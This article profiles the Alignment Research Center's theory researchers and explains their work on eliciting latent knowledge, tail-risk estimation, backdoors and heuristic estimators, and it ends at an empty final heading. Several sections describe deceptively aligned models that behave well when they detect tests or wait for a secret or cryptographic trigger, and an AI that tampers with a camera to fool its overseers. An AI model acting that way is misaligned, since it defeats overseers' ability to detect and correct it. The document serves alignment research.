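# Mark Xu, Eric Neyman and the theory researchers of the Alignment Research Center

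## Who are ARC's theory researchers, how were they hired, and where did they go?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers look for ways to keep future AI systems in line with human interests, a problem called alignment. Paul Christiano, who had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. He holds a doctorate in statistical learning theory from the University of California, Berkeley.

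Two groups once shared the ARC name. One, led by Beth Barnes, tested AI models for dangerous abilities. It split off in 2023 and is now called METR. The ARC name now properly refers only to the other group, the theory team, though many people still confuse the two because the evaluations work became better known.

The theory team wants to predict what a neural network will do from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of only testing it. ARC's stated goal is currently to outperform random sampling at understanding what networks output. The team is dissatisfied with any method for which someone can tell a plausible story of eventual failure, so it can reject most proposals on paper, before anyone builds them. ARC concedes that this approach may miss methods that work only because real networks happen to have some helpful structure.

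### Sampling, mechanistic estimates and heuristic arguments

Sampling means running a network on random inputs and recording the outputs. A very small network might be a single artificial neuron with two inputs. It multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it's positive and zero otherwise. If you draw both inputs from a standard bell curve and run the neuron ten thousand times, the outputs will average about 2.

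A mechanistic estimate gets to that number from the weights, without running anything. Adding two independent bell curves gives another bell curve, in this case with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a little calculus puts the average output at 5/√(2π), or 1.99. For an average there is not much to choose between the two methods. Rare events are another matter. The neuron's output exceeds 25 for roughly one input in 3.5 million, so ten thousand samples will almost certainly contain no example, while the bell-curve formula gives the figure at once. (Real networks have many layers, and past the first one the numbers inside them no longer follow an exact bell curve. That is where the research problem starts.)

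A heuristic argument gives a best guess about a mathematical quantity without proving it, and people can revise the argument when someone points out structure it missed. Twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13, are the standard example. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 190 tries. But a prime that large is odd, so *n* + 2 is also odd and is more likely to be prime than a random number. Correcting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate to about one in 145. The same method gives an estimate of 8,248 twin pairs below one million, and the true count is 8,169.

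In its June 2023 hiring call, ARC placed this kind of reasoning between two better-known kinds, formal proof and mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers networks into parts people can follow. A formal proof is final and a machine can check it, while interpretability produces tentative accounts that need a human reader. ARC wants accounts that are open to revision and that a machine can check.

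The practical motive is preventing rare harm. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, explains the arithmetic. Tests might show that a model does something terrible on at most one input in a million. That bound is far too weak for a model with billions of users over many years, and nobody can run enough tests to establish a chance of 10⁻³⁰. But if the disaster requires three separate conditions, each with a chance below 10⁻¹⁰, multiplying them gives a chance below 10⁻³⁰ without that many tests. The multiplication is only valid if the conditions are independent, and checking that requires understanding the inside of the network.

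### The team

ARC started with two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, who were its only research staff as of December 2021. Xu had spent much of that year publishing essays on AI risk and the theory of reasoning. One was a guide to Garrabrant induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. ARC went on to work on a similar problem.

Two doctoral students who later joined the staff first came in 2022. Eric Neyman was an intern that year. Neyman wrote his thesis in theoretical computer science at Columbia University under Tim Roughgarden, on how to reason about uncertainty when information, communication or computing power is limited and when the experts who supply the forecasts have motives of their own. Victor Lecomte visited in the summer of 2022 while a student at Stanford. He worked there on computational complexity, the study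 of how much computation a problem requires, before he turned to AI safety, according to MATS's profile of Victor Lecomte. (MATS is a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established mentors.)

By June 2023 Jacob Hilton had joined the permanent team, bringing it to three, and up to three temporary members worked with them at any time. Gabriel Wu came from Harvard as an intern. At ARC's Berkeley office, he did the work for a 2024 paper with Hilton on estimating how often a language model produces a very rare output.

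Wilson Wu is a staff researcher. According to his MATS profile, he had already worked on two other approaches to interpretability: compact proofs, which turn an understanding of a network into a short formal guarantee about its performance, and singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a model's possible weights shapes what it learns. George Robinson came from Oxford, where he was a doctoral student in algebraic number theory.

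Mike Winer is the physicist on the team. According to his CV, he earned a bachelor's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a 2024 doctorate on quantum chaos at the University of Maryland, then spent a postdoctoral year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He was officially affiliated with ARC while at the institute, then took a research post at ARC. His MATS profile says he studies small artificial cases in which a mechanistic estimate can beat methods that treat the network as a black box. ARC has also worked with two outside computer scientists, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin.

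In September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. Harshita Khera handles operations, and Christiano sits on the board with Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin. ARC wrote in 2021 that it hoped to grow significantly over the next few years, but in nearly five years it grew only from two researchers to five, and several people left in that time.

### Hiring

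ARC advertised for one or two more researchers for early 2022 in December 2021, on the same day it published its report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Most of all, it wanted people who were excited by the report's method, in which one researcher proposes an algorithm and everyone then looks for a case that breaks it. Applicants didn't need a research record, but it helped to have thought hard about alignment or to have experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts. They had a two-hour remote interview and then a day on site, though ARC preferred a longer trial if the candidate could manage one. Salaries ranged from $150,000 to $400,000 a year. Interns earned $15,000 a month for one to three months, and ARC invited undergraduates, graduate students and people changing career to apply.

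Eighteen months later, the team had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so ARC had more need for researchers with a strong theoretical background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. It pointed candidates to sample problems, some purely mathematical, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, and others much more loosely defined. Applicants first took a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, then had a half-hour non-technical call, and then the day on site. The salary range did not change.

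In its June 2023 call, ARC also made short visits the main route to a full-time job. Visiting researchers would come for one to three months so that ARC could judge whether they suited a full-time role, and it expected to invite about half of them to stay. ARC could also offer a full-time job straight away, but expected to do so only for people whose research record an outsider could easily judge. Hiring through visits was slow and took up much of a three-person team's time. Researchers typically met their adviser about twice a week, so each visitor took hours away from the adviser's own research.

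Christiano left in 2024 for the US government, where he became technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and stopped processing applications, expecting to reopen in the second half of the year. It is not clear whether it kept to that timetable, but it was recruiting again by December 2025. By then, researchers usually joined through a ten-week visit, followed by a permanent post if both sides wanted it. ARC was especially interested in computer scientists, mathematicians and theoretical physicists. Its interest in physicists was also evident that year when Winer gave talks at Yale and the City University of New York on the team's work.

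Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, as the newsletter issue *8/4* reported. ARC then advertised two posts that were not for theorists. A chief of staff would take over hiring, operations and most other management outside research. An automation lead would build tools that let AI models do more of ARC's technical work, and would secure the team's access to models and computing power. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a vacancy for an automation lead in Berkeley at $200,000 to $600,000, with a deadline of 1 September 2026. This is very probably ARC's post, since the title, city and date all match. If so, the top of the salary range was 50% higher than the most ARC had offered its theory researchers in 2023.

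ARC's general hiring page is mainly for researchers. ARC offers visiting posts all year round, normally for ten weeks, and reports that most of its team members joined that way. It applies a much higher standard when hiring someone directly into a permanent post. Most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, and experience with machine learning experiments is welcome but optional. ARC is also "tentatively" taking expressions of interest from engineers for automation work, but it has no timetable for hiring one and may not hire any.

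The team also meets people through MATS. MATS's profile of Eric Neyman describes him as an ARC researcher, and its mentors also include Lecomte, Winer and Wilson Wu. A fellow works on a mentor's problem for a season, so both learn whether the fellow can do this kind of research before discussing a job. It is unclear how many fellows have gone on to ARC.

### What the work is like

The 2025 visitor had a background in statistical physics and did not fill out an application form. Winer and the visitor talked at a workshop on AI and physics in New York. Winer then came to Yale to speak and, over dinner, suggested a trip to Berkeley, which lasted two weeks.

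ARC works from Constellation, a shared office that houses some fifteen to twenty AI safety organisations, including Redwood Research. A visiting physicist had expected abstract work, because ARC was known for being unusually theoretical, and was surprised at how concrete the problems were. The team provided a few small projects suited to a physicist. People spent days at a whiteboard arguing about how to solve some hard combinatorics problem, and met regularly to discuss whatever had got stuck. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* compares the place to a university computer science lab, with its projects, papers and talks. This agrees with ARC's own account from 2023, in which people mostly worked alone on a piece of a larger problem and met once a week to discuss, among other things, which problems were worth working on.

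David Matolcsi was a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after he arrived, he volunteered to write public explanations of the team's agenda. He kept putting them off because he could never state the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood it best. He blamed himself for much of ARC's silence in those years. His difficulty also suggests that in 2024 a good part of the agenda existed mainly in the heads of Xu and Christiano, who left for government that year.

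### Where people went

Matolcsi published his explanations after he quit, in a series of posts about the obstacles ARC faces. ARC recommended the posts on its blog, although they are mostly sceptical. By then he was working at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that deals with AI.

Gabriel Wu is now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, according to MATS, after finishing a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science at Harvard, where he also directed the AI safety student group. He kept working on the subject after he left Berkeley, and his 2025 undergraduate thesis, under Sitan Chen, is about estimators for understanding neural networks.

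There is less evidence about Xu and Neyman. Xu still gave ARC as his workplace in May 2025. A year later, ARC's team page listed him as an outside collaborator and Neyman and Robinson as staff. By September 2026 all three had been removed from the page without explanation. Xu therefore stopped being staff between May 2025 and May 2026, but he may still work with the team, because the September version has headings for full-time researchers, operations and governance but none for collaborators, and it also leaves out Lincoln and Aaronson. It is not clear where else he works.

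It is unclear whether Neyman is still at ARC. His profile on the forum LessWrong listed him there in May 2026, and his own website still described him as an ARC researcher in July, though the website may have been out of date. His name is missing from a list of full-time staff, so he may have left over the summer or moved to an arrangement other than full-time research. Neither he nor ARC seems to have announced a change.

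Several other people have spent shorter periods at ARC. ARC credits one piece of research to a group of staff, visitors and collaborators that included Zihao Chen, Jacob Stavrianos, Jiawei Li and Michael Sklar, but does not distinguish the visitors from the collaborators. It is also unclear where they worked afterwards.

According to his MATS profile, George Robinson has left ARC and now works independently in London, where he wants to lead research supporting ARC's agenda. For MATS's winter 2026 cohort, he offers projects on replacing randomised estimates with mechanistic ones, on finding heuristic explanations for mathematical statements, and on the theory of heuristic arguments itself. His requirements resemble those in ARC's calls. Fellows need the mathematical maturity of a strong undergraduate in mathematics, physics or computer science at a leading university, and should preferably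 be able to make progress without a formal problem statement. Basic machine learning engineering skills are optional. He expects each fellow to try a few problems and to be working almost entirely on one of them by the third week.

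## What did Mark Xu contribute?

Xu did most of his published research with other people. The best-known piece is the December 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which he wrote with Christiano and with Ajeya Cotra, who was not on ARC's staff. The report is about how to train a model to report facts that it has worked out but that people cannot check for themselves.

### The diamond and the camera

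Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's locks and machinery, and the owner watches through a camera. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a proposed series of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. The AI searches through many possible series of actions, rates the footage predicted for each by how good it would look to a person, and carries out the series with the best rating.

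Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted footage looks perfect, so the plan gets a top rating. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor had to work out that the picture would be there, so the information must be somewhere inside it. This is roughly what *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* means by saying that the model "knows" about the tampering. The paper has no formal definition of knowledge and sticks to cases where nobody would argue about it.

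The natural fix is for the developers to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard cases.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage. If a thief walks off with the diamond in full view, both answer "no". If the thief leaves a convincing picture of the diamond, the translator still answers "no" but the simulator answers "yes".

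Training cannot separate the honest reporter from the simulator because people wrote the training answers, and only for cases where they could tell what had happened. In those cases their beliefs were true, so both reporters get the same score, and more questions of the same kind won't change that. If some of the answers are wrong, the simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores higher than the honest reporter.

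### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a possible world, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a dishonest one. In most of the report, both the AI and the humans reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows that show what depends on what. Real networks are much messier, but the researchers see no reason to think this would make honesty easier to achieve.

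One proposal is to have a trusted person attack the vault and then label the footage. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws and the attacker uses number 9. Someone watching thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and decides the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this watcher gets the answer wrong, as the builder hoped. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough watcher, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter makes no mistakes in training, but it would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

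The builder could use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. That might take far more computing power than training the predictor did, because a network can learn to predict something without anyone being able to explain it. (Compare a model that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why.)

Other proposals look at how the reporter works as well as what it answers. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so perhaps training should favour simple reporters. This helps while the predictor is small, but as the predictor gets bigger and stranger, translating it gets more complicated, while simulating a human stays about as complicated. Favouring fast reporters runs into similar trouble, but Xu and his co-authors were more hopeful about it and could not rule out a version that works.

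No method in the report survived every counterexample. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The authors insisted on a worst-case solution because they feared that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone had time to find another.

### The prize

ARC then invited the public to take the builder's role. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposal that could handle all the counterexamples described so far. The contest ran in January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, 32 proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Jacob Hilton, who later joined ARC, was one of the winners.

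The number and quality of the entries surprised the judges, and some of the tricks and counterexamples were new to them. But most entries followed approaches ARC had already considered. The judges could sort about 90% of the entries into a few families, each with its own counterexample. They had expected less convergence among people working separately.

Sam Marks won a prize for the idea that training could penalise a reporter for switching its answers suddenly. In a series of thefts, a thief might take one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. At that point a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while a direct translator's answers hardly change. The judges' counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences.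 Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but can completely change the world it describes, so an honest reporter would also have to switch its answers suddenly.

Several other winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that an initially honest reporter needs only small updates at each step. Many machine learning researchers have a similar hope about AI in general. The judges objected that a stronger predictor may develop a completely new way of modelling the world. It could then be easier for the reporter to add a human simulator for the new part than to learn to translate it.

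A prize meant only that a proposal had got past the older counterexamples, and ELK remained unsolved. ARC later tried checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes explaining why the diamond appears in footage without tampering, then testing whether that explanation holds for new footage.

### Estimating the chance of a disaster

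ELK is hard partly because nobody can give a computer an exact definition of "diamond". In September 2024 Xu published *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an Alignment Research Center essay about a problem that is much easier to define, which is estimating how often a model will do something disastrous. The essay describes joint work with Hilton, Lecomte, Matolcsi, Neyman, Robinson, Gabriel Wu and Thomas Read.

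Developers usually train a model to do well on average. A failure on one input in a billion barely affects that average, however terrible the result. Developers try to make up for this with adversarial training. A "red team" looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and the developers train the model until those inputs are harmless. But users may try things the red team never thought of, or put more effort into breaking the model. A model might also deliberately behave well when it detects signs of a test.

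Xu's example is an AI engineering assistant that takes a project description, *x*, and suggests an action, *M*(*x*). A catastrophe detector, *C*, is a program that outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it wouldn't. Xu wants to estimate the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 when *x* is drawn from a distribution *D*, a random process that generates project descriptions. He assumes that developers can run *C* during training but can't practically run it on everything the assistant suggests afterwards.

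If *D* only generates the sort of project that the developers had in mind, a low estimate is weak evidence about what will happen once the public has the assistant. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. *D* has to be wide enough to give such inputs some probability, however small. Xu suggests using the red team as *D*. The team's way of inventing inputs is a random process, and it might have, say, one chance in a trillion of producing a disastrous one. The team would almost certainly never find that input, but someone could still try to estimate that probability.

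This could expose deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because it recognises that it is being trained. Such a model may be extremely good at telling tests from real use, but it will presumably make occasional mistakes. A harmless model would cause a catastrophe far less often, because a catastrophe requires a complicated series of steps that no system is likely to take by accident. The gap between the two rates is so large that even a crude estimate could tell the models apart.

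### How to estimate something you never see

Suppose that *C* flags an action only if it scores too high on 20 different measures at once. Suppose also that a different feature inside the network pushes up each score, and that each feature is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active on the same input is 10⁻⁴⁰.

Xu describes two ways to do this for a whole network. Both treat *M* and *C* as one long network and work through it layer by layer, using an approximate description of one layer's activations to get a description of the next layer's.

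The simpler method describes each layer with a multivariate bell curve, using only the average of each activation and the covariances between them. It comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, an earlier paper that Xu co-wrote. The other method describes the activations as a sum of many features that switch on independently of each other. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, a common interpretability tool, but an ordinary autoencoder learns from samples, which will probably never include a catastrophe. Xu's version calculates its training objective from the distribution instead. But the objective mostly rewards a good description of typical behaviour, so the description might leave out a "lethality" feature that rarely matters. He left the choice of a better objective as a major open question.

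Xu considered the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, and presented it because it is easy to explain. In Read's example of what goes wrong, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer calculates the same function again and checks whether the answers match, which they always do. But a method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was calculated will treat the two answers as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match. In experiments up to that time, the team had also failed to beat importance sampling, a method that tries more of the suspicious inputs and then corrects for the oversampling.

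### Objections to the plan

Nobody knows how to build the detector. Xu would start with a weaker AI that people trust, give it plenty of time, and let it question the stronger one and run its own experiments. The stronger AI might still fool it, but Xu replies that the plan can work even if the detector misses most catastrophes, because even a small chance of catching one gives a deceptive model a higher measured rate than a harmless one. The plan fails if the detector has no chance of catching some catastrophes and the deceptive model knows which ones. It could also fail if harmless models set off false alarms more often than deceptive models get caught. To solve both problems, Xu hopes to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions the AI chose because they look harmless. That is close to the unsolved part of ELK, so the detector brings back some of the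 difficulty that the cleaner definition seemed to avoid. Xu gave the detector low priority because he thought the estimation methods were more likely to fail.

One reader raised a different objection in the discussion *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?* If the detector is one quick run of a weaker model, developers could use it to monitor the AI's actual outputs, which would solve most of the same problem. If it is a long investigation with questions and experiments, it is no longer the kind of single network that Xu's methods handle. The essay only partly answers the first point, by noting that blocking an action in an emergency could itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative.

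The input distribution is harder to defend. Xu suggests adding random noise to the training inputs, or having other AI systems generate realistic dangerous ones. He concedes that neither would catch every deceptive model. A model might wait to misbehave until it sees the solution to a particular cryptographic puzzle, which it expects someone to find one day but which no red team can produce. To catch it, the estimator would have to understand future inputs as well as the model does, and Xu only hopes this is possible.

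There is also the mathematical objection that accurate estimates of this kind are at least NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every network. Xu illustrates his answer with logical formulas made of clauses, each of which is true unless three conditions all fail. A random assignment makes one clause true with probability 7/8, so multiplying gives about a 67% chance that three clauses are all true. In Xu's sample formula the real figure is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%. Multiplying is right on average for formulas picked at random. It can be badly wrong for a formula that someone designed, but the estimate could then use information about how they designed it. Xu hopes to do the same for a trained network by following the training process and updating the estimate along the way.

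ARC kept this goal in *Competing with sampling*, where it aims for an algorithm that estimates the same quantity from an explanation of the network, even if the explanation is as large as the network and no human can read it. Outside ARC, Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study a source of rare harm that Xu's set-up leaves out. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that normally gets a safe reply may occasionally get a harmful one.

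### Backdoors

Also in September 2024, ARC released a paper on backdoors by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu. (The authors are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who did what.) A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on a secret trigger and act normally almost everywhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, the conference version, define a game for functions that output 0 or 1:

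1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function that gives a different output on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

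The trigger has to be random. If attackers could choose it, they could take any two functions that almost always agree and present either one as the original, and the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on ε and the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the proof guarantees that the best defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

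To do this, the defender trains new models on small samples of the suspect function's outputs and takes a vote of their predictions on the input in question. In this example each sample has at most 200,000 inputs, so there is at most a 20% chance that it includes an input on which the original and backdoored functions differ. Most of the new models therefore learn the original function. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the defender flags the input.

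This strategy can take exponential time. For fast defenders, Xu and his coauthors prove that any class of functions that is easy to learn from examples is also easy to defend, though the reverse does not hold in general. They also prove that, given two standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for ordinary logic circuits of reasonable size. The attacker changes the circuit's output on a single input and then scrambles the circuit so thoroughly that a fast defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

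Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, are very easy to defend when the inputs are uniformly random. The defender counts the questions asked about an input and treats it as suspicious if there are too many. Only about one random input in a billion reaches the end of a particular branch with 30 questions, so a long branch is a good place to hide a rare change, and a tree of modest size seldom sends an ordinary input there. The check takes about as long as running the tree once. The paper calls this kind of defence mechanistic because it depends on how the function got its answer. It has few other examples, and Read found a backdoored formula that defeats one obvious way of extending the idea.

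The companion post, the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, compares a deceptive model to the backdoored function and a well-behaved one to the original. The trigger is any clue that training is over. At first this looks good for the defender, because if the two models disagreed often, ordinary training would expose and remove the bad behaviour. So ε is probably small enough for the voting strategy to work.

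But a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, so it isn't random, and new models trained in the same way might become deceptive too. ARC therefore doubts that the voting strategy would work against deceptive models. It has more hope for mechanistic defences, but these have clearly succeeded only for decision trees, which are far simpler than neural networks. Training is unlikely to produce anything like the scrambled circuit in the proof, though people already struggle to read ordinary trained networks. Developers can watch the whole training process, which gives them an advantage over the defender in the game. In the proof, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger.

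### Advice and opinions

Xu explained how he does this kind of work in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022), which he based largely on conversations with Christiano. He thinks theory is much closer to experimental science than people imagine, with small worked examples in place of data. A researcher decides what should happen in realistic cases, turns that into simple cases, writes an algorithm that handles them, and looks for a case where it fails. Xu would start to worry after about three days on the same step.

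One of his simple cases has two cameras. Each shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. "The diamond is there" is clearly a good answer for a reporter, and "both cameras show a diamond" is a bad one. But if a single hack affects both cameras, the diamond and the hack have exactly the same effects, and no algorithm could tell which is which. When Xu gets a result like this, he goes back to the real vault and asks what the simple case left out. He also advises researchers to be as specific as possible, to push through tedious calculations, and to avoid anything that "smells like philosophy".

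Xu has also suggested that too many AI safety researchers may work at Anthropic compared with Google DeepMind. He warned that people might come to see company safety teams as corrupted after an AI disaster short of extinction, though he didn't think anyone on those teams had that reputation yet. He also argued that many alignment researchers should move to AI control until the two fields are about the same size. AI control looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

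In the discussion that followed, Xu doubted that anyone can identify the main bottleneck in AI safety just by thinking about it. He preferred to try many things and see where they fail, although he supported people who believed they had found the bottleneck and wanted to work on it. He hoped to leave all the confusing philosophical questions to a "long reflection", a future period when humanity could take its time over them. Meanwhile, he wanted to use AI control to help produce AI systems that would keep humanity's long-term options open. He still spent most of his time on ARC's agenda, which he hoped might one day solve "the entire problem".

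## What have Eric Neyman and his co-authors argued?

Xu's plan for estimating the chance of a disaster depends on reasoning from a network's weights to a number that people can trust. In a 2022 paper and two posts from 2025, Neyman and his colleagues tried to describe what that reasoning would look like, why it should be possible, and how accurate it should be.

### Best guesses without proof

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu start from a rule that mathematicians already use, called the presumption of independence. If you know the chances of two events but nothing about how they are connected, you multiply them to estimate the chance that both happen, and revise the estimate if you later find a connection. The authors credit the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of the rule. They wanted a version that a computer could apply.

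Their main example is the twin primes. Before any correction for divisibility, the rule predicts about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs up to *N*, which grows without limit. Applying the rule again to all the possible pairs gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes. As of 2022, nobody had proved that there are.

But the uncorrected argument also gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, like 2 and 3. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. So a probability of 1 here doesn't mean certainty, because the argument accounts for chance but not for a connection that nobody has noticed yet.

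A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and outputs "true", "false" or "don't know". The paper calls for a similar program for guesses, a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it, including none, and always returns a numerical estimate. Take the logical circuit (*a* AND *b*) AND (*b* AND *c*), where each input is a fair coin flip. With no arguments, an estimator might treat the two halves as independent and put the chance of a "true" output at 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If someone then points out that *b* appears in both halves, the estimate should rise to the correct value, 1/8.

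Christiano and his co-authors list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for *X* + *Y* should equal its estimate for *X* plus its estimate for *Y*. If it is given a proof that *X* is at least zero, its estimate for *X* should never fall below zero. Repeating an argument should not change the estimate.

Even the first of these properties is surprisingly hard to satisfy. Suppose an estimator always picks the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds that anyone has proved. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of the products *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). These estimates add up to 2, although the products always add up to 1. Neyman and his co-authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and their own best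 attempt sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

A good argument can also make an estimate worse. If three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, the natural guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the original guess of 0 was closer. Someone who wants to mislead could exploit this by choosing which arguments to present.

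Garrabrant induction, which Xu had written about, doesn't solve the problem. It would give weight to heuristic arguments after they had made enough good predictions, but it couldn't identify a good one without that record. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates for some kind of quantity are predictably 10% too low, it should already have raised them.

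### No outrageous coincidences

An estimator like this is useful only if there is usually a good argument to give it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. ARC believes the same of neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing about its structure explained it.

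The evidence from mathematics is encouraging but tentative. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They were judging their own arguments, and said that people shouldn't take the figure too seriously. Matolcsi raises the Hadamard conjecture as a possible exception in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The conjecture is that, for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but the team couldn't find a simple argument for it.

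In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman set out a version of Gowers's idea that is precise enough to be true or false. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3*n* bits into another string of the same length so that you can always work out the input from the output. Neyman suggests building a random one from *n*² layers of small gates, each of which shuffles the eight possible values of three bits.

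The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that does too, so you would expect about a thousand matches. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, the chance of no matches is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have no matches for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

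The conjecture is that there is a fast program, the verifier, that can check such reasons. It reads a circuit and a string of advice, and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with no matches, some reasonably short advice must make the verifier accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice may do so. ("Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.)

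The verifier must be allowed to make mistakes on the remaining 1%. A circuit that leaves the first *n* bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the rest has roughly a 37% chance of having no matches by luck. The verifier has to accept all such circuits that have no matches, and since it can't distinguish these from the ones that do, it will accept some of those too. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim and a famous open problem. Even the 99% version may be impossible to prove, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has no matches by luck.

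ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and has not worked on it directly for some time, although its research plan partly relies on it. If the conjecture were false, ARC might lose confidence that networks are explainable and change direction. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from outside ARC, proves that with one extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

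In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) replace the circuits with random neural networks. The coincidence is now that no input from a given set produces an output made up entirely of negative numbers. This is surprising only if a network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They show that wide, deep networks meet this condition only if the activation function, the fixed non-linear function that each layer applies, has an average of zero over a standard bell curve.

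The S-shaped function tanh passes this test. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails because each layer makes the outputs for different inputs more alike. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from ReLU's output fixes the problem. The result covers only untrained networks, and for most activation functions it requires a width that grows exponentially with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

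### Matching sampling

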